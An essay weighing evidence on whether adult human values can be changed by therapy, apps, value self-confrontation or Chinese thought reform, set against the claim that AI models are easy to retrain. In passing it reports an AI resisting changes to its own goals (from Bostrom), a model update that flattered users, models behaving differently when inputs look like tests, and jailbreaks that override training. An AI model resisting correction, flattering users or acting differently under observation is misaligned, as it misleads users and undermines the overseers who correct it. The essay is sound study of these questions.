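# Attempts to change adult human values, and what they show about retraining AI models

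## What is the claim that humans resist value change and AI models do not?

People have long used preaching and punishment to try to change the values of adults. In the twentieth century, governments and doctors added more organised methods: political re-education in prisons and camps, therapies that aimed to alter sexual orientation, psychiatric drugs, brain surgery and, later, electrodes implanted in the brain. A value here means a lasting disposition to want something or treat it as important. The results of these attempts are evidence of how far anyone can change a person's values once they have formed.

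Attempts to change adult values also bear on an argument about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that engineers can correct the values of a trained AI model, whereas nobody has comparable means of correcting an adult human's. If this is right, developers can repair a model that comes out of training with bad values; otherwise, they may have only one good chance to get its values right. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose set out a version of this view in essays in 2023. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science. *The conscience of AI*, a 2024 profile from Oregon State University, quotes him as saying that AI is "ultimately a lot easier to control than people are". But his main fear is that a few governments and companies will own a great deal of obedient AI.

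### Weights, fine-tuning and rollback

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, not on rules that someone wrote out. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes weights as numerical parameters that adjust how the model prioritises different parts of its input. A large model has billions of them, and they play roughly the same role as the strengths of connections between nerve cells in a brain.

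Training sets the weights. Developers first choose a measure of error, the "loss": how badly, say, the model predicts the next word of a text. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for all the weights at once, which small changes would reduce the loss fastest, and the training software makes those changes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and *η* for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times.

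Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that already works. Developers choose new examples or a new reward, and training adjusts the model's existing weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, credits this method with turning ungovernable language models into helpful assistants.

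Rollback is cruder and involves no training. Developers keep saved copies of a model's weights and restore an old one when a new version behaves badly. On 25 April 2025, the company OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the start of the rollback to 28 April, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the restored version as more balanced. People have no saved copies to restore, but rollback helps with a model only if a good earlier copy exists and someone notices that the new one is worse.

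### The claim in its holders' terms

Pope uses "control" to mean anything one party does to steer another's behavior, and he sorts the methods into prompting, training and direct intervention on cognition.

Prompting means changing what someone sees and hears in order to change what they do. It includes offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. Its power over humans is limited because people remember lies and resent threats. A developer, however, controls everything that reaches a model, can try many versions of a message without the model detecting this, and can often use the model's internals to find the wording that works best on it. No one faces consequences for bullying or deceiving a model, either.

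Pope uses "training" to mean intervening in how someone learns. Parents, schools and propaganda ministries do this to people, but they influence only a small part of a person's experience. The brain learns from that experience through some mix of prediction and internal reward that no outsider can set. A model's developers, by contrast, choose all of its data, set the reward for each action, and can test the outcome in millions of situations.

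Humans rarely intervene directly on each other's cognition. One example, from Pope, is getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable. Drugs and devices are poor tools for altering a brain, and the law forbids most attempts. An employer may not, for instance, implant electrodes in an employee's reward centres to make them more devoted. AI researchers routinely do the equivalent to models.

He adds that the methods will improve faster for models than for people. Spending $50 million to gain perfect control of one human would be a poor investment, but if the same sum were spent on a model, its owner could copy the result without limit. Experiments on models are also cleaner. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose point out that researchers can reset a model's "memories" after each trial, which psychologists cannot do with people, so the trial repeats exactly and the model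 never adapts to the experimenter.

All this concerns control, though, which is different from changing values. A prompt changes what a model does in one conversation but doesn't change its weights. Pope argues that "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, don't count against controllability, because the model is still under someone's control and typically follows whichever technique was applied last. That is a fair point about control. But if the latest technique usually prevails, the developers' training has not held very well, and the argument should trouble anyone who wants a model with dependable values.

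The companion claim is that if people could observe and modify everything that goes on in a human brain, they could use an optimisation algorithm to calculate the exact changes to its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) that would produce a desired change in behaviour. It appears both in Belrose's essay and in the joint one, which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). People can't do this, because a brain has some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, scanners pick up only coarse traces such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Belrose therefore calls the brain a "black box" and an artificial neural network a "white box", because developers can read and rewrite every weight in it. Byrnes grants the difference in access but doubts that it settles much. In a comment on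 Byrnes's post, Belrose extends the claim beyond language models to more or less any AI whose makers align it by optimising its insides directly rather than by offering it incentives.

Neither Pope nor Belrose says that human values never change. Belrose finds it striking how well crude methods of instilling values work, since most people take on the values of their culture. Their complaint is that these methods are unreliable, because nobody can guarantee that an intervention will push behaviour in the intended direction, and children often do the opposite of what their parents tell them. But children are still forming their values. The stronger claim that nobody can correct an adult's values once they have formed needs evidence about adults, and these essays contain very little.

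An older expectation about AI was the opposite. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from altering them. Humans, he noted, often seem happy to let their values drift. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20*, described a practical dilemma. An unintelligent agent may be unable even to represent human values, while a superintelligent one may "resist our attempt to meddle with its motivation system", which he also called a belated attempt at "brainwashing".

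### Values, and what can pass for them

Much of the disagreement depends on what is supposed to change. Suppose a woman cares about honesty, is timid by temperament, lies to her employer on Monday, and on Tuesday signs a statement that the company's interests come before everything. Her honesty is a value. Her timidity is a disposition, a stable tendency to feel or act in a certain way, like anxiety, impulsiveness or sexual attraction. Her lie is a behaviour, and by signing the statement she professes a belief. A tranquilliser might make her less timid without changing how much she values honesty, and a threat of dismissal could probably get her to sign quickly.

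The same four things can differ from one another in a model. It may state good principles when a user asks for them, have a stable habit of flattery, and give a blunt answer on one occasion. This matters for the synapse claim, which is about achieving a desired change in *behaviour*. An optimiser improves whatever somebody can measure, so the behaviour may change without the value changing too.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman developed the most useful vocabulary for that question. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three processes by which one person accepts influence from another, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates them. A man who gives up meat can illustrate all three.

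In compliance, he gives up meat to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. His partner's parents disapprove of meat and he wants to keep the peace, so he eats lentils at their table and buys a burger on the way home. The new behaviour lasts as long as they can observe it, directly or indirectly.

In identification, he gives up meat because of a relationship that helps define who he is. His friends are vegetarians and he thinks of himself as one of them. He now skips the burger even when he is alone, and he would sincerely say that eating meat is wrong. Then he moves to another city, the friendships fade, and within a year he is eating chicken. Kelman added this category because some extreme cases did not fit a simple contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, such as religious conversion and "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession, group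 criticism and study. Kelman thought that beliefs did change in these cases, but that they never became fully part of the person's own value system and still needed outside support.

In internalisation, the man gives up meat because doing so fits his existing values. He has always hated cruelty, and a writer he trusts persuades him that farming involves a lot of it. He now refuses meat even among strangers, stops buying leather, and perhaps decides that mussels are fine. Kelman expected internalised behaviour to be flexible and a little idiosyncratic because it interacts with the person's other values.

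Belrose also uses the word "internalise" for machines, and suggests that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations. This definition includes the independence Kelman had in mind but leaves out the fit with existing values. In Kelman's account, the influencer changes the person's view of which actions serve the values the person already has. Many re-educators wanted to install a value foreign to all the person's other values, and none of Kelman's three processes does that.

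### Five tests of a changed value

To compare how a prison camp, a drug and a training run affect values, we need to ask the same questions about each, and five are enough.

1. Is the change large? The comparison should be with where the value stood before, and with similar people or models that nobody treated. Moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" on a questionnaire is a change but hardly a conversion.
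2. Is it specific? The intended value should move in the intended direction while other values stay put. A drug that dulls every desire will dull the unwanted one too.
3. Is it lasting? It should outlive the pressure, the prescription or the electric current. Kelman built his theory largely to separate temporary, superficial change from the lasting kind.
4. Is it general across situations? It should appear in places unlike the one where it began, and when nobody is watching.
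5. Is it free of damage elsewhere? Memory, intelligence, mood and health should survive in a person, and skills in a model.

Each of these is worth little without the others. For example, replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers would remove any bad value completely, permanently and in every situation, but it would also make the model useless. Some treatments of people have had a similar effect, to a lesser degree.

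### Why confession and good conduct are weak evidence

Reports of success in changing people very often rely on what those people said or did while somebody still had power over them. Kelman's doctoral research shows how misleading this evidence can be. Seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed one group to support the message and offered them an attractive, assured reward, while another group had much more freedom. The pressed pupils conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that attitudes had changed most among the pupils with more freedom.

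The 1958 experiment tested the three processes. Black college freshmen listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards, another as attractive, another as expert and trustworthy, and a fourth, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires: one with the speaker watching over the answers, one with the speaker only brought to mind, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change only under surveillance. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it only when the speaker was watching or had been brought to mind. Only the credible speaker produced a change that appeared in all three conditions. Hearing a single recording is very different from spending months in a cell, and even the private answers were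 given on a form. But in other settings too, a change that shows up under surveillance could have come from any of the three processes.

A little arithmetic makes the same point about confession. Suppose that one prisoner in ten has really changed his convictions, and that release depends on confessing. Say 95% of the changed prisoners confess, and 90% of the unchanged ones. Among those who confess, the share who have changed is then

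$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.105$$

or 10.5%, against 10% before anybody opened his mouth. The numbers are invented, but any numbers will give a similar result so long as both kinds of prisoner have nearly the same reason to confess. The confession may be perfectly sincere in some cases. It just does very little to identify them. Good conduct under guard has the same weakness.

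Honest people can also be mistaken when they report their own values. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know precisely what they are. Someone who has spent a year in a programme may also badly want it to have worked. The man with the vegetarian friends would have passed any private interview before he moved.

Better evidence comes from people who have left the programme and the others in it, gain nothing by pleasing those who ran it, and face a choice in which the old value and the new one favour different options. Researchers can present a model with such a choice thousands of times, using identical copies, although a model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

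## How much do adults change without coercion?

Adults' values drift as they age, and some people use therapy or an app to try to change themselves. These uncoerced changes give a baseline for judging coercive methods. If a prison governor claims to have changed an inmate's values, the change should be larger than a few more years of life would have brought, or than a willing person could have managed with some help.

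### Change when nobody intervenes

Psychologists mostly measure values with questionnaires. Some of the best known come from Shalom Schwartz, who sorted values into ten broad kinds, including security, achievement, power and benevolence. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person resembles them. Bardi and Goodwin describe a person's values as a hierarchy, in which a value's position affects what the person notices and does. Personality questionnaires usually cover the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Most of the research on deliberate change concerns these traits, which are dispositions rather than values.

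"Stable" can mean several things. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, compared Americans' personalities in adolescence and 50 years later, and used four different measures of stability to do it. Two of them matter most here. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another, and researchers express it as the correlation between earlier and later scores. Mean-level change is the movement of the group's average. Suppose four people rate the importance of security from 1 to 6, and do so again ten years later:

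| | First survey | Ten years later, case A | Ten years later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with first survey | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Everyone moves by one point in both cases. In case A they all move up, so the average rises by one point and rank-order stability is perfect. In case B half move up and half move down, which changes people's ranks but not the average. A researcher who reported only one of the two figures could make either group appear unchanged.

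Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. To get a feel for these numbers, take two people at random and ask how often the one who cared more about security at the start still cares more at the end. If scores follow a bell curve, the probability is

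$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. For 0.69 this gives about 74%, when pure chance would give 50%. So the order is fairly stable but a good deal of reshuffling goes on, although some of that will be noise, since nobody fills in a questionnaire the same way twice.

Adults' values appear to be about as stable as their personality traits. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports nearly equal rank-order stability for the two over three years, with average scores for materialism and unmitigated self-interest falling a little. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reports that when other people rated someone's values three years apart, their ratings were as consistent as the person's own. This suggests that the stability isn't just a habit of describing oneself in the same words, though the raters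 may also have had fixed ideas about the people they rated.

Researchers disagree about whether people's values stop changing with age. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), based on a 12-year panel, found change mainly in young adults and none in the oldest generation. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who analysed 11 years of data from 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70, found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood.

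All of this describes what happens when nobody is trying to change people's values. A man who has put security first for thirty years may be very resistant to change, or he may never have had a reason to reconsider. We can distinguish these explanations only by studying attempts to change people.

### What therapy does to personality

The largest collection of such attempts is *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), by the psychologist Brent Roberts and five colleagues. The data existed almost by accident, because clinical psychologists had for decades given out personality questionnaires along with their usual measures of symptoms, though few cared much about personality itself. The review covers 207 studies, with 20,024 participants and a mean age of 36 according to Healio (2017). Most participants had received psychotherapy, and some had taken antidepressants.

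Over an average of 24 weeks, trait scores improved by *d* = 0.37. The statistic *d* is a difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_2 - \text{mean}_1}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A change of 0.37 would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. People with anxiety disorders changed more than people with drug or alcohol problems, and the type of therapy made little difference. In a later summary, Roberts says the speed surprised the team most, because the bulk of the change came in the first month and levelled off after three months. By then, Medical Xpress (2017) reports, patients' self-rated emotional stability had risen by about half as much as it would over an adult lifetime. Therapy looks powerful by this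 comparison, which also shows how little most people's emotional stability changes over several decades.

Better scores after therapy may reflect recovery from depression rather than a change in underlying disposition. People go to a therapist when they feel terrible, and someone who is depressed will agree that she worries a lot. Her score improves when the depression lifts, even if her disposition is the same. Roberts gives three replies, though he admits they are not decisive: treated groups changed more than control groups in true experiments, people who were not in distress also changed in the few non-clinical studies, and the gains showed no sign of fading more than a year after therapy ended. The follow-ups, which about 50 studies had, are the most persuasive evidence, but depression can also stay away for a year. The studies were also small, averaging 91 participants.

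Even at face value, the result is limited. Roberts said in a University of Illinois news release, "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert." Patients also went to therapy to feel better, not to change what they cared about, so the studies show little about values.

### Choosing a trait to change

Hudson et al. (2018) estimate that roughly 85–95% of people would like to change somewhat on each of the Big Five personality traits, nearly always in the direction that society approves of. Wanting to change seems to help a little. In the two 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change*, people who set out to increase a trait tended to report more of it by the end, along with more of the daily behaviour that goes with it. The researchers also tested two ways of speeding this up. One had no effect, but the other succeeded by teaching people to make specific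 if-then plans, such as "if a colleague sits down next to me at lunch, I'll ask about her weekend".

In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial using a smartphone app called PEACH. They recruited 1,523 people, who each chose a trait and the direction in which to change it, then used the app for three months. A chatbot in the app talked to them daily, set small tasks and encouraged them to reflect. People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of *d* = 0.52, and people who wanted less of one reported a decrease of *d* = 0.58. Both changes were still present three months after the programme ended. The control group got the app after one month, so the randomised comparison covers only the first third of the programme.

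When asked, friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, but rated them as smaller (0.35). The decreases they saw were too small to distinguish from chance (0.22). This may be because most people who want less of a trait want to worry less, and worry is easy to hide.

A more detailed analysis of the same trial makes that guess less convincing. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) split each trait into narrower parts. People who had chosen extraversion said they had become far more sociable (0.89) but barely more assertive (0.12). Their friends reported no significant change in sociability, which is easy to observe, but did eventually report more assertiveness (0.40). Among people who had chosen conscientiousness, self-rated productiveness rose by 0.64 and self-rated responsibility did not rise, while observers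 saw no significant change in any part of the trait. The groups with observer ratings were small, so observers' ratings could have missed real changes. But if both sets of raters were seeing the same change, they should at least have agreed on which parts of the trait had changed.

Olaru and colleagues also found that only 36.2% of the original participants completed the questionnaire at the end of the programme, and that they had been more conscientious at the start than those who dropped out. The change was not very specific to the traits people were working on, since some parts of other traits shifted too.

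According to Neuroscience News' *Which Personality Traits Can Be Improved Without Personal Motivation?*, Hudson found that conscientiousness can rise even in people with little motivation to change it, whereas improving emotional stability probably requires their commitment. If that is right, an employer could make an indifferent worker more organised but would struggle to make him calmer.

### What the control groups did

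People who join a study about changing their personality expect to change, and that expectation may influence their answers on the final questionnaire. Recent trials have tested for this effect, and their results raise doubts about those of earlier trials.

*What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 2,094 people in total. Some participants worked for three months on becoming more like their ideal selves, and others worked on accepting themselves as they were. Both groups ended up happier and closer to their ideals, but people on the waiting list improved by about the same amount. The third study suggested that this was because an advertisement promising personality change may attract people who are already changing, and may lead them to report progress whether or not they have made any.

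An even bigger trial, *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, added a placebo. Its 3,434 participants spent eight weeks practising a character strength they had chosen, did a placebo activity, or waited. The training improved how people felt and acted from moment to moment more than the placebo did. The two worked equally well on lasting traits, and both worked better than waiting. People reported more extraversion and agreeableness and less neuroticism. Friends and relatives saw no difference in the chosen strength between the three groups.

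In this trial, the people around the participants didn't notice a change, as they should have if it was substantial. Participants may still have changed in smaller ways. Perhaps any structured activity that makes people think about themselves for eight weeks does some good, and a change that came from hope would still count.

Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion*, tried another way to avoid relying on self-report alone. They ran eight weekly two-hour group sessions for 165 adults aged 19 to 78. Besides the usual questionnaires, participants took a reaction-time test of how readily they associated themselves with words like "calm" or "talkative". Self-rated emotional stability rose by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, and the 100 people still taking part a year later had kept the gain. On the reaction-time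 test, extraversion increased during the course but emotional stability did not. This analysis did not use the study's waiting-list group, so participants' expectations could account for some of the self-rated gain.

People over 50 put in more effort than younger people and improved just as much, although the researchers had expected younger people to change more. If older adults' traits change less in ordinary life, it may be because fewer things push them to change, rather than because they can't.

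In *Volitional Personality Development*, a recent review of the field, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues call for randomised trials with active controls, measures of behaviour as well as ratings by others, and long follow-ups, features that most of these studies lacked.

### Rokeach and the students who ranked freedom above equality

Far fewer researchers have tried to change values themselves. The best-known attempt began in 1966 at Michigan State University, where the social psychologist Milton Rokeach argued that a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values determine many or all of the attitudes. On this theory, changing one value should also change many attitudes.

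Rokeach tried to change people's values by showing them a contradiction in those values, while other psychologists tried to shift attitudes by getting people to act against them or by telling them that people they admired disagreed. He asked students to rank a list that included "freedom" and "equality", and many put freedom near the top and equality well down. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), he then told the students that they evidently cared about freedom for themselves but not for other people, and that the gap between the two values was widest among opponents of civil rights. Rokeach expected the students to feel dissatisfied with themselves and to change their values to get rid of the feeling. By his account, they moved equality up their lists, and it was still higher when he tested them again months later.

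A student who has just learned which ranking looks selfish also knows which one to give next time, so a changed ranking may not reflect changed values. Kelman's experiments give reason for this caution, since some opinions changed only when the speaker was watching. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss*, a later field experiment, is harder to dismiss because it measured body weight, and the field has little evidence of this kind. It started from the observation that successful dieters valued "wisdom" more, relative to "happiness", than unsuccessful ones did. The experimenters randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to a version of Rokeach's method, to group discussion, or to no treatment. The first group lost more weight over two months and kept it off for another year, and their rankings of wisdom rose in the meantime. This is one small study, with about 29 people in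 each group, and a change in values is only one possible explanation for the weight loss.

Rokeach's method also depends on what people already care about, because a student who doesn't mind being selfish has nothing to feel uncomfortable about. In Kelman's terms, Rokeach was aiming at internalisation.

### How far willing people get

Willing adults who work on a trait for a few months typically report changing it by a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. If a man who is less outgoing than 84% of people changed as much as the average PEACH user with a goal of that kind, he would end up less outgoing than about 68% of people by his own account, and about 74% by his friends' account. It is unclear from the placebo trial how much of this small change would be due to the programme.

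Any estimate of how much adults' values change without coercion would be guesswork. The experiments suggest that a short, well-aimed argument can lead someone to rank a value higher, and perhaps affect their behaviour for a year. But the participants already valued equality and wisdom, and most would have approved of the direction in which the experimenters pushed them. The experimenters did not try to make anyone embrace a value they had rejected.

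## Did "thought reform" convert prisoners?

Willing people can change themselves a little with help. After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists set out to remake the convictions of an entire population that had not asked to change. In a few prisons, they controlled almost everything inmates heard, read and did for years. If coercion can change an adult's values, it should have done so there.

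Robert Jay Lifton was an American psychiatrist who had examined prisoners returning from the Korean War. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) traces the word "brainwashing" to Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had heard Chinese informants use the phrase *hsi nao*, "wash brain". Lifton rejected the popular idea of brainwashing as an irresistible, almost magical way to control a mind, but he considered thought reform one of the most powerful attempts ever made to manipulate people. The popular idea helped persuade the CIA to experiment on people with drugs and electric shocks.

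The Chinese designers of thought reform saw it as medicine. They believed that anyone who had grown up in the old society carried its "ideological poisons" and needed treatment. In 1942, Mao compared the work to removing an appendix to save the patient. In *Brainwashing*, the MIT social psychologist Edgar Schein adds a more practical explanation. He points out that Marxists expected people's beliefs to follow from their class, and expected urban workers to make the revolution. Mao had few urban workers, so he recruited peasants and found that they could learn to be Communists. His army also had to fill its ranks with captured enemies. The Soviet secret police would isolate a prisoner, extract a confession for a public trial and then get rid of him, whereas the Chinese put him in a group and hoped to keep him.

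Most Chinese people experienced thought reform in a study group of ten or twelve at work, at school or in their village. The political prisons used the most intense version, which is also the best documented because foreign prisoners described it after their release.

### How the prisons did it

Lifton broke the process into twelve steps and traced how two men went through them. Charles Vincent was a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years before his arrest, and Father Luca was a Catholic missionary.

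The captors first took control of the prisoners' surroundings. Schein describes prisons where guards allowed no letters in or out and the only newspapers were Communist ones. Prisoners were called by number and needed permission for everything, including using the toilet, for which they might have two minutes. In crowded cells, the men slept huddled together and all turned over on a signal. A Westerner usually shared his cell with several Chinese prisoners who had made more progress in their own reform and believed that the cell could not advance until he did. They pressured him to reform day and night. If his hands were manacled behind his back, he also needed his cellmates' help to eat.

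Captors then attacked the prisoner's idea of who he was. Vincent's captors told him that he was not really a doctor and that medicine was only a cover. Luca's told him much the same about his priesthood. They treated any protest as insincere and responded with more abuse.

The authorities treated a man as guilty from the moment they arrested him, but they usually didn't tell him what he had done, so he first had to work that out. Everyone around him was certain of his guilt, and he began to feel guilty in a general way. He soon had better reasons to feel guilty, because his captors made him denounce friends and colleagues. One priest had to coax a confession out of another, who looked like a wild animal after months of solitary confinement. The first priest washed the man's clothes, helped him to rest, and advised him to admit whatever the Communists might already know.

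By this stage many prisoners were close to collapse. Some thought of little but suicide, and others heard voices. Luca believed for a time that his consul was visiting the prison.

Often the treatment then improved without warning. One priest, summoned before the judges on Christmas Day, found a sunlit room with no guards, and the judges offered him tea and cigarettes. They apologised for his treatment and promised to finish his case if he made a really good confession. In Lifton's account, this kindness did more than the chains to get prisoners to take part in their own reform, because it showed them a way out. But prisoners benefited only if they could see what the officials wanted. Luca got a rest after a month, but he could not work out what to say and soon lost his privileges again.

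Prisoners usually began by inventing crimes, which the officials rejected. Next they confessed everything they could remember. Eventually they learned to judge real events from "the people's standpoint", which made anything that could have harmed the Chinese people a crime, regardless of intent. Schein gives the example of an innocent letter about a trip through farming country, which could have given America useful economic information. Luca's final confession, which followed a great many others, was two short paragraphs long and contained the two crimes that the officials had selected for him at the beginning.

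Group study became more intense once the treatment had softened. Lifton found that Communist doctrine mattered mainly as a tool for taking apart the prisoner's past. For example, an instructor asked one priest whether he believed in serving others. He did, but a servant had made his bed and swept his floor at the mission, and the instructor then asked him who had done that work.

The instructor used the priest's existing values against him, as Rokeach did with his students, but unlike the students, the priest could not go home after the session.

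Prisoners were promised release if they reformed. An official told one prisoner that there was a road to life and a road to death, and that reform was the road to life. But Lifton found that the date of a Westerner's release depended more on international politics than on his progress. This makes the results easier to judge, because the prisoners who got out included some who had not satisfied the authorities.

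Schein divided this process into phases. In "unfreezing", the captors wear down a prisoner's strength, his ties to other people and his self-respect until he is ready to be influenced. In "changing", he discovers that looking at himself from the people's standpoint solves the problems prison has created for him. He usually discovers this through a cellmate he has come to identify with, and Schein thought the unanimity of the cell was crucial. The change lasts only with what psychologists usually call "refreezing", in which the new attitudes fit in with the person's other values and people at home support them. Kelman had expected converts of this kind to go on needing outside support, and a prisoner converted through his cellmates loses their support when he goes home.

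### What became of the Western prisoners

Lifton planned only a stopover in Hong Kong in January 1954, but stayed seventeen months and interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese. Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries, and the others included businessmen, journalists, a sea captain and a housewife. Most had just come out of prison, and on average they talked to him for fifteen to twenty hours.

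He sorted the Westerners' responses into three groups: the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. "Apparent" was a sensible word, because what a person first said after release was a poor guide to what he would believe later, and sometimes to what he believed at the time.

After three and a half years in prison, Vincent sounded like a convert. When he met Lifton, five days after crossing the border, he asked whether Lifton stood on the people's side or the imperialists'. But what he saw in Hong Kong was already making him suspicious of the Communists too, and he felt safe in neither world. He longed for the prison, where life had been simple and had made sense. Luca had an easier time because the Church took him back at once. He had never seriously thought of giving up the priesthood, but he now doubted whether his missionary work had been moral.

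Three and four years later, Lifton visited many of the Westerners again in Europe and America. By then they had reworked their memories of prison, which makes the early interviews especially valuable. Lifton titled his summary chapter on the aftermath "Recovery and Renewal", but he titled another, about a priest named Father Simon, "The Converted Jesuit". He judged that even the "rebirth" the prisons aimed at was a basic modification of the old self and never a total replacement. The officials seem to have settled for this, since they let Luca remain a priest provided he was on good terms with Communism.

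Schein's figures help show how rare lasting conversion was. The Chinese arrested several hundred Westerners on the mainland, but perhaps no more than fifty went through the full process. The others were held in solitary confinement, shared cells with "reactionaries", or treated their study sessions as a daily chore. Nearly all the alleged successes came from one Peking prison, whose staff were more skilled and motivated. Some prisoners confessed but retracted everything as soon as they were free.

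Of the Americans who left prison sounding like Communists, several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said, and several others wavered. But several still believed after returning home that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, and some were grateful. People in this group tried to live by what they had learned, even when other Americans were hostile to them.

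Schein doesn't say how many people he means by "several". If five people out of fifty changed for good, the success rate was one in ten, after years of total control and terrible suffering. That is low for a method with such a reputation, but not zero. These few people also had nothing to gain by continuing to pretend in America.

It is less clear that the prisoners had acquired new values. According to Schein, the lasting changes centred on ethical principles that Communism shares with other systems, such as unselfishness and working for the good of humanity. A missionary who comes home convinced that he was selfish and snobbish towards the Chinese has changed his view of himself and of Communism a good deal, but he may be judging himself by the Christian values he already held. Schein also thought that genuine change required a predisposition, and some of the prisoners had come to China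 unsure of who they were or what they believed.

### American prisoners in Korea

During the Korean War, American prisoners made broadcasts for the enemy, signed peace petitions and, in a few cases, confessed to germ warfare that had never happened. Many people in the United States concluded that the Chinese had brainwashed the prisoners, and the idea of brainwashing became famous.

In *The Code of Conduct* (1971), Thomas Wolters, an Air Force officer, reports that the enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 2,730 died in captivity. Twenty-one refused to go home after the armistice. Of those who returned, 192 had done things serious enough for the authorities to charge them. Wolters also repeats the popular claim that nearly a third of the prisoners collaborated.

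Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated mean very little, because Schein reports that they range from 10% to 70% depending on what counted as collaboration. Signing a peace petition or serving on a camp "peace" committee could count. Many men did such things to get food or medicine, or without realising how the Chinese would use them. In Kelman's terms, this was mostly compliance. Schein says there was virtually no ideological conversion. The 21 men who refused repatriation were about one in every 210 survivors, and even they may not have been believers.

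This was a failure, but the camps used a much weaker method than the Peking prison. The daily lectures were crude. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. Prisoners also found self-criticism hard to take seriously. A man might have to confess to his whole company that he had spat in a forbidden place, and he would usually use enough slang to mock the proceedings, though they still humiliated him.

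Prisoners in Peking also had cellmates to win over and please, whereas in Korea the Chinese separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, and planted so many informers that friends stopped trusting each other. This let the Chinese run the camps with few guards and hardly any organised resistance. It probably also made conversion less likely, because men who withdrew from everyone around them had nobody to convert them.

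Recently declassified Chinese documents suggest that this change of purpose was deliberate. Early in 1951 the Chinese army began an ambitious programme of Communist indoctrination for its American prisoners. Its political officers expected to find fellow workers whom Wall Street had deceived. By June they had found that many of the prisoners were rallying around Ku Klux Klan groups, which disrupted the camps and resisted the lessons. After mid-year, the Chinese largely gave up trying to convert the Americans and concentrated on controlling them, by dividing them and getting them to police and punish themselves.

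The famous failure therefore came from an experiment that its designers abandoned within months. It had also begun when large numbers of prisoners were dying of cold, hunger and untreated illness. Still, the Chinese abandoned it because it was going badly, which is some evidence against the method. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had put several thousand Americans through the Peking treatment, but it would have required many skilled staff and reformed cellmates.

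The camps reliably damaged prisoners. Those who returned were emotionally constricted and unwilling to get involved with other people, and psychological tests showed that their thinking was somewhat impaired. Some took weeks or months to feel comfortable in a close relationship again.

### Chinese soldiers and the choice to go home

Americans were never the main target of thought reform. Its effects on Chinese people matter more for judging it, but the evidence on those effects is harder to interpret.

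*Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) drew on interviews with Chinese prisoners of war in Korea, as part of a research programme for the US Army. Besides loyalty in battle, the Chinese army required its soldiers to know the official ideology, agree with it, and use it to explain, justify or condemn the smallest details of their own and their comrades' behaviour. They practised this in sessions for airing grievances, in lectures and discussion groups, and in rounds of criticism. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi considered an army close to an ideal setting for the method because it can watch its soldiers all day.

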